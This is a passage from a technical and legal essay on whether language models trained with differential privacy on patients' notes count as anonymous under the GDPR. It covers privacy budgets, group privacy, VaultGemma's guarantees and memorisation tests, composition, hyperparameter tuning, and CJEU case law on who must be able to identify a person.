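| | Full curve | 2.0% | 3.4% | 25% |

The company should therefore ask its engineers for the whole curve. At ε = 8 the improvement is large, but few regulators would accept that the risk is insignificant if the limit still allows the accuracy of guesses about a diagnosis to rise from 1% to 25%. The limits are also averages over the possible training runs, so a single run could reveal more.

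### Which values are small enough

The EDPB gives no percentage for "insignificant". The case law disregards a means of identification on grounds such as disproportionate effort or a legal prohibition, which do not translate directly into a value of ε. At ε = 0.1 for each patient, the company could reasonably argue that nobody would treat a patient differently because of a change of 2.5 percentage points. At ε = 1, the argument depends on what the attacker could learn. Learning that someone attended a general hospital matters less than learning that she attended an addiction clinic.

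Developers of neural networks usually choose larger budgets. Kulynych and colleagues describe ε below 10 as a common rule of thumb in deep learning. Some critics consider such budgets almost meaningless, among them David Sánchez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, who have also defended k-anonymity. In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) explain the objection with randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability p and otherwise gives the opposite answer, so no single answer proves anything. The technique satisfies differential privacy with budget ε if p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 8, people would tell the truth about 9,997 times in 10,000, so the technique would hide almost nothing.

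Blanco-Justicia and colleagues accept that very small budgets, such as 0.01 or 0.1, give real protection. They cite Dwork's advice to keep ε at or below 1, and reject the common view among machine learning researchers that values between 1 and 10 are safe. They argue that with budgets that large, DP-SGD amounts to adding noise and hoping it helps, so developers have to measure the protection afterwards, which they seldom do. In the paper's experiments, ordinary methods of preventing overfitting gave a better balance of accuracy, privacy and computing time than DP-SGD.

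*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) replies that the yes-or-no survey is an unusually bad case. In the original version of randomised response, with two coin flips, people told the truth 75% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If the question were instead which of 3,790 emoji someone used, the randomised answer at the same ε would be correct less than 0.1% of the time. Raising that to 75% would take an ε of about 9.3. A large ε can therefore leave a lot of uncertainty when there are many possible answers.

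The emoji example is a good guide to the risk of disclosing facts that are hard to guess, such as a patient's random insurance number. But Blanco-Justicia and colleagues are right about ε = 8 for yes-or-no facts, such as whether she has HIV. The company has to show that the risk is insignificant even for the facts that are easiest to guess.

Defenders of larger budgets also point out that real attacks succeed much less than the bounds allow. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which training with ε above 10 still prevented practical reconstruction attacks. Cyffers agrees that large budgets often work well in experiments, but thinks theorists still have to explain why. This evidence is encouraging, but a company that defends ε = 8 by citing failed attacks is relying on the attacks researchers have tried so far, rather than on a limit that holds for every attack.

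Cyffers also worries that complaints about ε drive developers towards methods with no guarantee, such as similarity metrics. This is a good reason for the company to use differential privacy even if it cannot make the privacy budget small. But being much safer than the alternatives does not by itself make a model legally anonymous.

The American standards agency NIST has not settled the matter either. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* was described in its draft (Near and Darais, 2023) as a first step, to be followed by a standard that should prescribe parameter settings or other solutions for the hazards the draft lists. NIST published the final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. On its website, NIST gives the example of a software vendor that promises customers that re-identification will be impossible, and says that the lack of standards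 makes differential privacy harder to use well. NIST guidance has no legal force in the EU, though an expert witness could use it to explain to a court what a claim of differential privacy must specify.

### The privacy unit and group privacy

According to Cyffers, the choice of neighbouring datasets deserves even more scrutiny than the value of ε. Near and Darais give an example of two guarantees with the same ε and δ that cannot be compared directly because their privacy units differ. For the company, whether the guarantee protects each note or each patient could easily matter more than whether ε is 1 or 2.

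The EDPB's with-and-without comparison removes all data relating to the person, so the matching privacy unit is all the data about one patient. Developers of text models often instead protect each training example or each sequence, a fixed-length stretch of text. A guarantee for one sequence implies a weaker guarantee for several, calculated using a rule called group privacy.

Suppose a patient has k notes and the training run protects each note with (ε, δ). Let D₀ be the dataset without any of her notes, and add them back one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the definition applies at every step:

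Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₂) ∈ S] + e^ε · δ + δ

Continuing down to D₀ gives

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

If a patient has k notes in the data, her ε is k times the ε for one note, and her δ grows even faster. With ε = 2 and ten notes, her ε is 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. An attacker who initially saw a one-in-a-million chance that she was in the data could end up more than 99% sure that she was. If δ for one note is one in ten billion, her δ is about 0.8%.

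Even then, the bound still offers some protection for facts that are very hard to guess. If a random twelve-digit number appears in all ten notes, the chance of guessing it correctly is at most about 0.05%, plus the 0.8% from δ. The bound gives no useful limit on guessing her diagnosis or whether she was in the data.

Group privacy gives a worst-case bound, and ten notes about ten unrelated visits may reveal much less than the bound allows. But a patient's most sensitive facts are often the ones that recur. A chronic illness will come up in nearly every note, and if the hospital prints the insurance number at the top of each page, the number will appear in the training data once per page. Doctors also copy passages from one note to the next.

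The company can correct for this in two ways. It can limit the number of notes per patient and divide the budget among them. For a patient with forty notes to have a total ε of 1, each note could have only 0.025. Alternatively, it can train with the patient as the unit. The program then samples patients instead of notes, averages the gradients from all of one patient's notes, and clips that average to length C before adding noise. A patient's influence on the sum never exceeds C, however many notes she has.

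Protecting whole patients rather than single notes makes it harder for the model to learn. If the 300,000 notes come from 30,000 patients, each patient is hidden among only a tenth as many units as each note would be. With the same noise and the same share of the data in each batch, the noise is up to ten times as large relative to the signal the model learns from.

A developer can also make ε look small by protecting only part of a record. Label differential privacy protects one value, such as the diagnosis, and treats everything else as public. Cyffers calls reporting a small ε on this basis deeply misleading, because the rest of the record is also sensitive if it predicts the diagnosis well. A company that protected only the diagnosis codes in its notes could not use that guarantee to show that the text of the notes was anonymous.

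### People who appear in other people's notes

Even a guarantee for each patient may not cover information about that patient in other people's notes. A note about one woman might say that her sister, a teacher in the same village, developed breast cancer at 35. If the sister is also a patient, removing the sister's own notes would leave this sentence in the dataset. The EDPB holds that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and that this can include information primarily about a relative. The EDPB's comparison would therefore require the company to remove the sentence too.

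Under group privacy, a person's total ε grows in proportion to the number of patients whose notes include her data. If she appears in her own notes and in those of three relatives, an ε of 0.1 per patient gives her a total of 0.4, which is still small, but an ε of 2 per patient gives her a total of 8. A small budget therefore leaves some room for mentions that the company failed to find.

A privacy budget set per patient does not adequately protect the doctors who write the notes. They are identifiable people too, and the notes contain their names, workplaces and sometimes their mistakes. A doctor who has written about 2,000 patients appears in 2,000 patients' records, so an ε of 0.1 per patient gives her a total ε of 200. The model could learn her name and clinic without exceeding any patient's budget. If it exposed her, it would still contain personal data, even if it protected every patient.

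Removing the names of staff and relatives before training is only a partial remedy. Names are fairly easy to find, but software will miss some descriptions, such as "her brother, the mayor". The problem is much worse for ordinary web text, because nobody has a list of the people it mentions or the pages on which they appear. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, recommend protecting all of a user's data together where developers can clearly match data to users. The company can do that for its patients, but a developer training on the web generally cannot.

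### Base models trained on public text

The company probably cannot avoid web text. A few hundred thousand notes are too few to teach a model fluent English, so developers usually start with a base model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of public text and fine-tune it on their own data. If they use differential privacy only for the fine-tuning, the guarantee does not cover the people in the public text, as in the CNIL's hospital example.

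In *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) question whether models pretrained on public web data and then trained with differential privacy should be called privacy-preserving. They warn that advertising these models as "private" could harm people and weaken public trust in differential privacy. They also doubt that the usual benchmarks show how well the approach works for sensitive subjects, which may hardly appear in public web data. Doctors' notes could well be an example.

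Public text can also contain personal data about people who never expected a model to repeat it. Cyffers mentions contact details in patents, which are public for a good reason, but people may not want a model to produce them in an advertisement. The GDPR makes no general exception for information that is already public.

The base model's training text and the company's notes may also overlap. For example, a patient who blogged about her illness might appear in both. Cyffers argues that developers should then count the public copies as part of the privacy budget. If the base model was trained without differential privacy, there is no finite budget to count.

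Under Article 4(1), information is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, even if someone else published it first. The company could respond that anyone can already download the base model, so its own version reveals nothing new about the people in the web text. This is a fair argument about how much extra harm the company would cause, but it does not make the information anonymous.

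### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a text generator with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. It was the largest open-weight model trained this way at the time. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles.

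The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also drew more often from sources it considered better, so the same document could appear in the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. Each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

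For a person who appears in only one sequence, the first table applies directly. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the sequence was in the data can become at most 88% sure. Sinha and McKenna say more informally that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide information that many sequences contain.

If Google sampled one short document seven times, ε for that document is 14. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite a report in which one of the inventors of differential privacy called a value as high as 14 pointless. For someone who appears in 13 different sequences, the δ term of the group privacy formula alone exceeds 1, so the formula gives no limit. Many people with a blog, a long employment history online or a few mentions in the local newspaper would appear in that many.

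The size of VaultGemma's δ is a smaller problem. The usual rule is that δ should be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences. VaultGemma's thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is about 0.8 in ten billion, and its δ is slightly larger than that. The rule guards against methods that publish whole records at random, which DP-SGD does not do. The same training run would also satisfy the definition of differential privacy with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε. Anyone who relied on the published ε and δ in a legal dispute would need an expert to explain this.

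Google also tested the model for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. No continuation matched the original exactly or differed from it by 10% or less, whereas every earlier Gemma model that Google tested had memorised some text.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages, left after filtering, that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and have only one possible continuation there. They avoided a random sample because they suspected it would mostly contain text that occurs only once, which models rarely memorise. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model with the same training data and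 no differential privacy. When allowed five attempts, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

Diwan and colleagues could not check which of these passages Google had used in training, and models can sometimes complete a text that was not in their training data. But in one example VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a long, random-looking string of characters, and produced the second half correctly. A lucky guess is not a plausible explanation. The case resembles that of an insurance number that appears in all of a patient's notes.

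They also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 attempts, the answer matched a real person they could find online. This is weak evidence of memorisation, since a model that combines common names with well-known employers will occasionally describe someone who exists. An accidental match would still be unpleasant for that person, but it would not show that the weights held their data.

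Neither experiment contradicts Google's guarantee, which never covered text that occurs in many sequences, but the results show that the privacy unit has practical consequences. Google DeepMind writes on its *VaultGemma* product page that the model "Helps ensure privacy compliance". That is true if it means VaultGemma is a better starting point than a base model without a guarantee. A claim that the model is anonymous under the GDPR would not hold for people whose information is spread over more than a few sequences, unless Google had other evidence about them.

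The company could fine-tune VaultGemma on its notes with a small privacy budget for each patient, which would give patients a good guarantee for their medical records. People in the web text would have a good guarantee only if they appeared in very few sequences. For others in that text, the company would have to test the model or narrow its claims.

### The cost in quality

Differential privacy made VaultGemma considerably less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, scored 40%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. The gap was smaller on a test of social common sense, where VaultGemma scored 46%, three points below Gemma 3 1B. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma's overall performance to that of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and estimate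 that private training is about five years behind non-private training.

Image classifiers also lose accuracy when trained with differential privacy. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary models reach about 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, while a fully private one reaches 39% at ε = 8. In early results collected by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, accuracy on a simpler set of images falls from 86% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. Better accounting can recover some of the lost accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues used the full curve f to decide how much noise to add and needed about 20% less for the same risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification task.

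The company's small dataset makes this harder. DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient, so for a model with d weights, the length of the noise after averaging over a batch of B examples is about σC√d/B, where C is the maximum length of the gradient that one example can contribute. Google trained VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, with σ at 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, so the noise was less than 4% of C. One such batch is larger than the company's entire collection of notes. With batches of 1,000 notes and the same σ, the noise would be about 19 times C. In practice the company would also need a larger σ, because each note would be in a larger share of the batches.

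Fine-tuning makes the problem manageable, because the company can keep the base model's weights fixed and train a small number of additional ones. With a million trainable weights instead of a billion, the same noise would be about 0.6 times as long as C. The company therefore has a technical reason to start with a strong base model, but the strongest ones have no privacy guarantee for the people in their training data.

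Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how fine-tuning with differential privacy affects a model's factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter base model whose training text ended in 2020, on 20,000 randomly sampled Wikipedia articles and 355 Wikipedia articles on science and AI that it had not seen. The privacy unit was 512 tokens. They then asked the model to write articles on the science and AI topics, split its articles into individual claims, and used another model to compare the claims with the real articles.

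| Training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, the model had learned almost nothing about the new AI topics and was no better than the base model, which had never seen the articles. It filled the gaps with false statements rather than leaving information out. Five graduate students who checked a sample of the claims by hand also found more unsupported statements from the private model, even at ε = 16. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to what the base model already knew.

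A wrong birthplace for an invented patient does no harm in the company's notes, but a wrong dose or an impossible combination of symptoms would make them useless for teaching. Ramesh and colleagues found that a differentially private model learns a fact only if it recurs several times in the training data, and that under stricter budgets the model failed to learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tried. Their strictest fine-tuning budget in the table was an ε of 8 for each 512 tokens, far looser than an ε of 1 for each patient. With a budget small enough to support a claim of anonymity, the generator would probably learn the style of the doctors' notes and the common illnesses in them, but very little about the rare ones.

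## Which later uses the post-processing property reaches

Under the post-processing theorem, no use of the company's weights can expose a patient beyond the privacy budget, provided the use takes no further information from the notes. The theorem doesn't exempt those uses from the GDPR, because someone can use an anonymous model to process personal data about people who were never in the training data. If the company advertises its weights as "anonymous for any downstream use", people could take this to mean that they can ignore the GDPR as well.

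The table assumes that the published weights are anonymous.

| Later use | More of the patients' budget? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Generating any number of notes | No | Outside the GDPR unless a note contains information about a real person |
| Compressing the model, or training another on its output | No | The original assessment carries over |
| Fine-tuning on other people's data | No | The new model may contain those people's personal data |
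| Combining output with outside data | No | The combination needs its own assessment |
| Asking about a named person | No | Question and answer are usually personal data |
| Fine-tuning again on the same patients' notes | Yes | The company must assess the new model and the old one together |
| Publishing a second model or statistics from the notes | Yes | The company must assess all the releases together |
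| Choosing training settings by trying them on the notes | Yes | The budget the company relies on must include this |
| Publishing scores computed on the notes | Yes, with no finite limit if the scores are exact | The scores can expose patients even if the model does not |
| Looking up the original notes to answer questions | The theorem does not apply | The system processes the patients' personal data |

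### Uses that leave the guarantee intact

A downloader who generates a million notes and searches them for a patient's insurance number is running one long computation on the model's weights, so a single bound covers the whole search. Suppose a model trained without her notes would put a random twelve-digit number in every note it generates. A million notes would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of including her number. If the model was trained on her notes with ε = 0.1, the probability is at most about 1.1 in a million, plus δ. With a billion notes, the probability without her data rises to about one in a thousand, and the bound rises with it, but the downloader could not tell which of the billion numbers was hers.

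Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one. Neither uses more of the privacy budget unless the company tests the smaller model on real notes and adjusts it based on the results.

A clinic might download the model and fine-tune it on its own patients' notes. The company's patients keep their guarantee, but the clinic's patients have none unless the clinic also uses differential privacy. The clinic therefore has to assess the new model's anonymity itself rather than rely on the company's claim. For anyone who was a patient at both, the guarantee covers only the company's training run, because the clinic has used their data again. An attacker might also fine-tune the model on text that resembles doctors' notes to try to extract memorised ones. The post-processing property covers this attack as long as the text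 does not come from the original notes.

The bound also holds when downloaders combine the model's output with outside data, because the proof holds whatever else they know. They may still infer something true about a patient. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a named woman broke her hip, and the model has learned that the hospital gives nearly all its hip patients a certain blood thinner. A reader can conclude, probably correctly, that she took it. The reader would have reached the same conclusion using a model trained without her notes, so the bound is not broken. The conclusion is still health information about an identified woman, and an insurer that recorded it would be processing her personal data.

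Linking a particular record in a released dataset to a named person is a different case. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, if that link identifies the person, the released dataset is itself personal data. If the link does not identify anyone directly, the controller should test the combined information against the three criteria again. This matters for the company's weights only if the model has memorised a note.

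### Several releases from the same notes

Another dataset does not count as outside information if it comes from the same notes. The EDPB shows why with an example about salaries. A company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. According to an internal report, there are six engineers, and five of them form a team whose pay totals €480,000. Neither document gives anyone's salary, but together they show that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The EDPB warns that attacks of this kind often combine several sets of statistics, especially sets produced from the same original data.

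The privacy budgets of such releases add up under composition. Suppose the company trains ten candidate models, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000 per patient, and publishes the best. It later publishes a table of diagnoses by district at ε = 0.2. The following year it fine-tunes the model again on the same patients' notes, at ε = 0.5, and publishes the new version. The last column shows how sure an attacker who starts at 50% can become that a patient was in the data, ignoring δ.

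| Use of the notes | ε added | Total ε | Limit on the attacker's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the published model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Training the nine other candidates | 4.5 | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| Publishing the table | 0.2 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuning again | 0.5 | 5.7 | 99.7% |

If the company reported only the budget for training the published model, it would claim an ε of 0.5, although adding all the budgets together guarantees only 5.7. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes tighter accounting methods, under which the total grows more slowly than the number of runs. If each run behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise, ten runs reveal as much as one run with about a third of the noise. At the same δ, the ten candidates then have a combined ε of about 1.8 instead of 5, which lowers the overall total to about 2.5.

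A new release can also undermine an old one. The first version of the model might have been anonymous when the company published it, but an attacker can now compare it with the second version and the table. If the total privacy budget is no longer small enough, the company may be unable to argue that either version is anonymous, and it cannot recall copies of the first. It therefore has to decide in advance how much of the budget to keep for later releases.

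The company may not control all the releases. If the hospital that supplied the notes publishes exact statistics about the same patients, the combined releases have no finite privacy budget. The company's model still adds no more than its own ε and δ to what the statistics reveal, but what an attacker can learn by combining the two also matters under the law.

### Choosing the training settings

The nine discarded candidates count towards the total because the company used them to decide which model to publish. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far to move the weights in each round and how many notes to include in each batch. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that works best.

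Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, give a small example of how this choice can leak information. They trained a simple classifier without differential privacy on 40 points, then on the same points plus eight outliers, and varied a setting that controls how heavily training penalises errors. With the outliers, the classifier was most accurate when the setting was about 8. Without them, it became less accurate as the setting increased. Anyone who knew the chosen value could therefore guess whether the data included the outliers. A single setting cannot reveal much, and eight outliers among 48 points is an extreme case, but the example shows that using differential privacy only for the final run does not give a guarantee for the whole process.

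Even if every trial run is differentially private, picking the best one can weaken the privacy guarantee. Suppose the worst possible result has probability p without a patient's notes and e^ε · p with them. The best of m runs is that bad only if all m are, which has probability p^m without her notes and e^(mε) · p^m with them, a ratio of e^(mε). In the worst case, publishing only the best model uses as much of the privacy budget as publishing all m.

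Papernot and Steinke build on earlier work by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar, who avoided this problem by drawing the number of runs at random. If the best result is very bad, the program most likely made only one run, which reveals much less about the patient. When δ is zero, the ε of the whole search is two or three times that of a single run, depending on how the program draws the number. This holds however many runs the program makes on average. The company would have to list the candidate settings beforehand, because this guarantee does not cover a search that uses early results to choose later settings.

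Scoring the candidates on the training notes also uses more of those patients' privacy budget. If the company sets aside other patients' notes for scoring, those notes influence which model it publishes, so those patients need a privacy budget too. Tuning the settings on public medical text, or not tuning them, would be simpler. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) develops a method that adjusts the remaining settings automatically, so a single run is enough.

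Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* that many developers count only the privacy loss from the final run. The researchers' experiments suggest that this usually does little harm. They had an attacker try to tell from the result of tuning which of two nearly identical datasets the developer had used. Under the most realistic assumptions, tuning leaked hardly more than a single run did, and even the strongest attacker learned far less than the general bound allows. They also proved a tighter bound for DP-SGD.

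Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, reached a similar result for image classifiers fine-tuned with differential privacy. They chose the settings using either the training data or separate data from the same population. Membership inference attacks were not significantly more successful against the final models tuned on their own training data. Keeping the settings secret would not protect the company much, however. Pradhan and colleagues could infer suitable settings from the model's behaviour, and an attack using these did almost as well as one using the actual settings.

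These experiments are reassuring about the likely harm to patients, but the ε that the company gives an authority as proof still has to account for the tuning. Papernot and Steinke suggest that developers who would find the higher figure prohibitive could report one ε for the final run and another for the whole process.

Tuning can also increase leakage without changing ε. Developers often tune for the best quality at a fixed privacy budget, which tends to mean larger batches and more training rounds. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) finds that these choices also increase the leakage that researchers measure directly. Where the privacy risks are well understood, it recommends setting upper limits on both the formal budget and the measured leakage before tuning begins. That would suit the company, since it knows which facts about its patients would do the most damage if leaked.

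### Publishing scores

The company will probably want to publish evidence that its model is realistic and safe, but the guarantee does not cover exact scores calculated from the notes. Ganev and De Cristofaro also tried their reconstruction attack on four kinds of generator trained with differential privacy on a small table. With ε at either 0.1 or 1, they recovered more than 95% of the outliers.

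In another test, the generator used only the distribution that the training records came from, never the records themselves. The attack still recovered 95% of the outliers, so the information must have come from the scores. Documentation that includes such scores can therefore reveal training records even when the model does not.

Hiding the scores and reporting only whether the data passed would reveal less, but Ganev and De Cristofaro warn that an attacker might still find approximate matches. Deleting generated records that resemble real ones leaves gaps in the output around the real records, and an attacker can look for those gaps.

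The company can still test its model. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* recommends measuring how well attackers can detect a person's presence in the training data or infer facts about them, even when the synthetic data is differentially private, unless ε is close to zero. The company can run these tests internally and show the exact results to the authority without posting them on its website.

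### Looking up the original notes

Many developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. If the documents are the company's original notes, the answer is f(M(D), D) instead of f(M(D)), and the theorem does not apply.

A doctor could ask such a system about a patient's latest visit and get an accurate summary. Even a model trained on none of the notes could provide it, because the information comes from the prompt. The same is true if the company puts a few real notes in a hidden prompt to show the model what style to use. In both cases the company is processing the patients' personal data and needs a legal basis and controls on who can ask.

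The downloadable weights would not include the search system, so this matters mainly if the company also runs an online version. The company could have that version search notes generated by the model instead of real ones. Those notes are output from the differentially private model, so searching them uses no more of the privacy budget.

### When users process personal data

The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous, in Opinion 28/2024, concerns output about the people in the training data. Output about other people does not make the model fail the test, but it can still be personal data for whoever produces or uses it.

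Suppose an employer downloads the company's model, types in a job applicant's age, medication and days of sick leave, and asks what illness she probably has. She was never a patient at the hospital. Both the input and the answer are personal data about her. Because the answer concerns her health, the employer would need an exception under Article 9(2) as well as a legal basis. A bank that uses a model to assess a loan applicant also needs a legal basis, and if it leaves the decision entirely to the software, it must comply with Article 22 on automated decisions too.

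The employer is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the applicant's data. A company that only publishes weights takes no part in that decision and never sees the question. If the company runs the model as an online service, the applicant's data pass through its computers, and it has duties as either a controller or a processor (an organisation that handles data on a controller's behalf). The EDPB confirms that the GDPR applies to personal data that a controller collects while operating a model, even if the model is anonymous.

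Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts users engaged in purely personal or household activities, which may include asking a model about a neighbour's symptoms out of curiosity. The neighbour then has little protection under the GDPR against private speculation, whether or not the hospital's notes about her were in the training data. The exemption would not cover posting the answer on a public website.

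### False statements about real people

A model can also produce false and damaging claims. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The crime was invented, but the answer gave the man's full name and details that resembled his real life. Jansen and Meyerdierks report in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that the Irish Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint by October 2026.

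They argue that an invented statement is personal data if it appears to be factual, but not if it appears to be fiction. This distinction is useful to the company because its model will invent patients, some of whom will share a name and an age with real people. A teaching exercise about a fictional Anna Berg with diabetes is not a claim about any real Anna Berg. But if someone asks the model what illnesses Anna Berg of a particular village has, and it outputs "diabetes", the answer looks like a statement about a real woman. Labelling the answer as fiction might not be enough to stop it being personal data if an employer recognised her and treated her differently because of it.

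In the Norwegian answer, the invented murder is no evidence that the model's weights hold the man's data. Correct details about his life might be, if the model could not have guessed them or found them through a web search. Differential privacy limits how much his own data can help a model get such details right, but the model can still generate a false claim that he committed a crime.

In fact, a small budget makes it harder to correct a falsehood by retraining. The definition also works in reverse, so adding accurate information about one person can reduce the probability of any output only slightly:

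Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] ≥ e^(−ε) · (Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] − δ)

Let S be the set of answers that accuse the man of murder, and suppose that a model trained without his data accuses him 5% of the time. If the developer adds accurate information about him and retrains with ε at 0.1, the probability of S cannot fall below about 4.5%, ignoring δ. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from his data, whether that data contains his secrets or shows that he is innocent.

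The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The operator of an online service could meet these duties at least partly by blocking certain answers, and the EDPB lists output filters among the measures for reducing risks once a model is in use. A company that has published a model's weights cannot make downloaders keep a filter. Each downloader who uses the model to make claims about real people would have to deal with inaccurate claims separately.

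The company could truthfully tell downloaders that nothing they do with the weights will weaken the patients' privacy guarantee, as long as they do not use the original notes. It should add that the guarantee does not permit every use of the model. Downloaders' own duties under the GDPR depend on what they type into the model, whom its answers concern and how they use those answers.

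## For whom the model must be anonymous

The same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, so a downloader's duties also depend on what that downloader knows or could find out about the patients. The company has the original notes, a business customer might have signed a contract not to attack the model, and a member of the public might be a patient's neighbour. Article 4(1) does not say which of them must be unable to identify a patient for the file to be anonymous, but the CJEU has worked out an answer in a series of judgments since 2016.

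### Five judgments on who can identify a person

German federal websites stored their visitors' IP addresses, with the date and time of each visit, to prevent cyberattacks and help prosecute attackers, according to SCL's *CJEU Ruling on Website Storage of IP Addresses* (2016). One visitor, Patrick Breyer, sued to stop them. The addresses were dynamic and changed from one connection to the next, and only the visitor's internet provider knew who had used which address. In a press release, *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU explained that such an address is personal data for the website operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's information. *Breyer* established that one person need not hold everything required for identification. It also established that a means does not count if the law prohibits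 it or if it takes so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant.

In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (2023), a German association of car parts dealers wanted better access to the lorry maker Scania's repair data, including vehicle identification numbers. A lorry's number appears on its registration certificate, next to the name and address of the certificate's holder. The CJEU held that the number is personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to a person. If the dealers had those means, the number would also be personal data "indirectly" for Scania when it made the number available to them, even if Scania could not identify anyone itself. The law firm Matheson pointed out in *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute “Personal Data”* that the court had avoided saying clearly whether only the abilities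 of whoever holds the data matter.

*IAB Europe* (March 2024) concerned an association of online advertising companies that had designed a system for storing a web user's choices about advertising in a short code. The association could not link a code to a user without its members' help, but its rules obliged them to provide the necessary information on request. The code was therefore personal data for the association too. The CJEU later grouped this case with *Breyer* in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), because in both the holder of the data had a legal means of getting the missing information from someone else. *IAB Europe* shows that a contract or membership rules can provide this legal means.

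The court decided *OC v Commission* on the same day, in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024). The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release accusing an unnamed Greek scientist of fraud. It mentioned her gender, nationality and approximate age, the size of her grant, the body that awarded it, and the fact that her father worked at the same university. A German journalist worked out who she was and published her name. The General Court had dismissed her claim because an average reader could not have identified her. The CJEU disagreed, since the law sets no conditions on who must be able to identify a person, and a press release is meant for journalists. Colleagues could recognise her, and a stranger could find her by looking through about 70 projects on the funding agency's website. She did not have to prove that any of these people had identified her. After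 the case went back, the General Court awarded her €50,000, according to LexisNexis' *CJEU clarifies indirect identifiability* (2025).

The 2025 judgment concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It labelled each comment with a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not match the codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, arguing that the comments were personal data for everyone as long as the SRB could match codes to names.

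The CJEU rejected that argument. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform people about recipients, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify the people concerned. The court sent the rest of the case back to the General Court. The case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* describes the judgment as explicitly confirming the "relative" approach to personal data.

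The EDPB had supported the EDPS in court, warning that a relative approach would let organisations share and even publish pseudonymised data without restriction. The CJEU answered by extending *Scania*. If it "cannot be ruled out" that later recipients have reasonable means of identifying someone, the data are personal both when they are transferred to those recipients and when the recipients process them.

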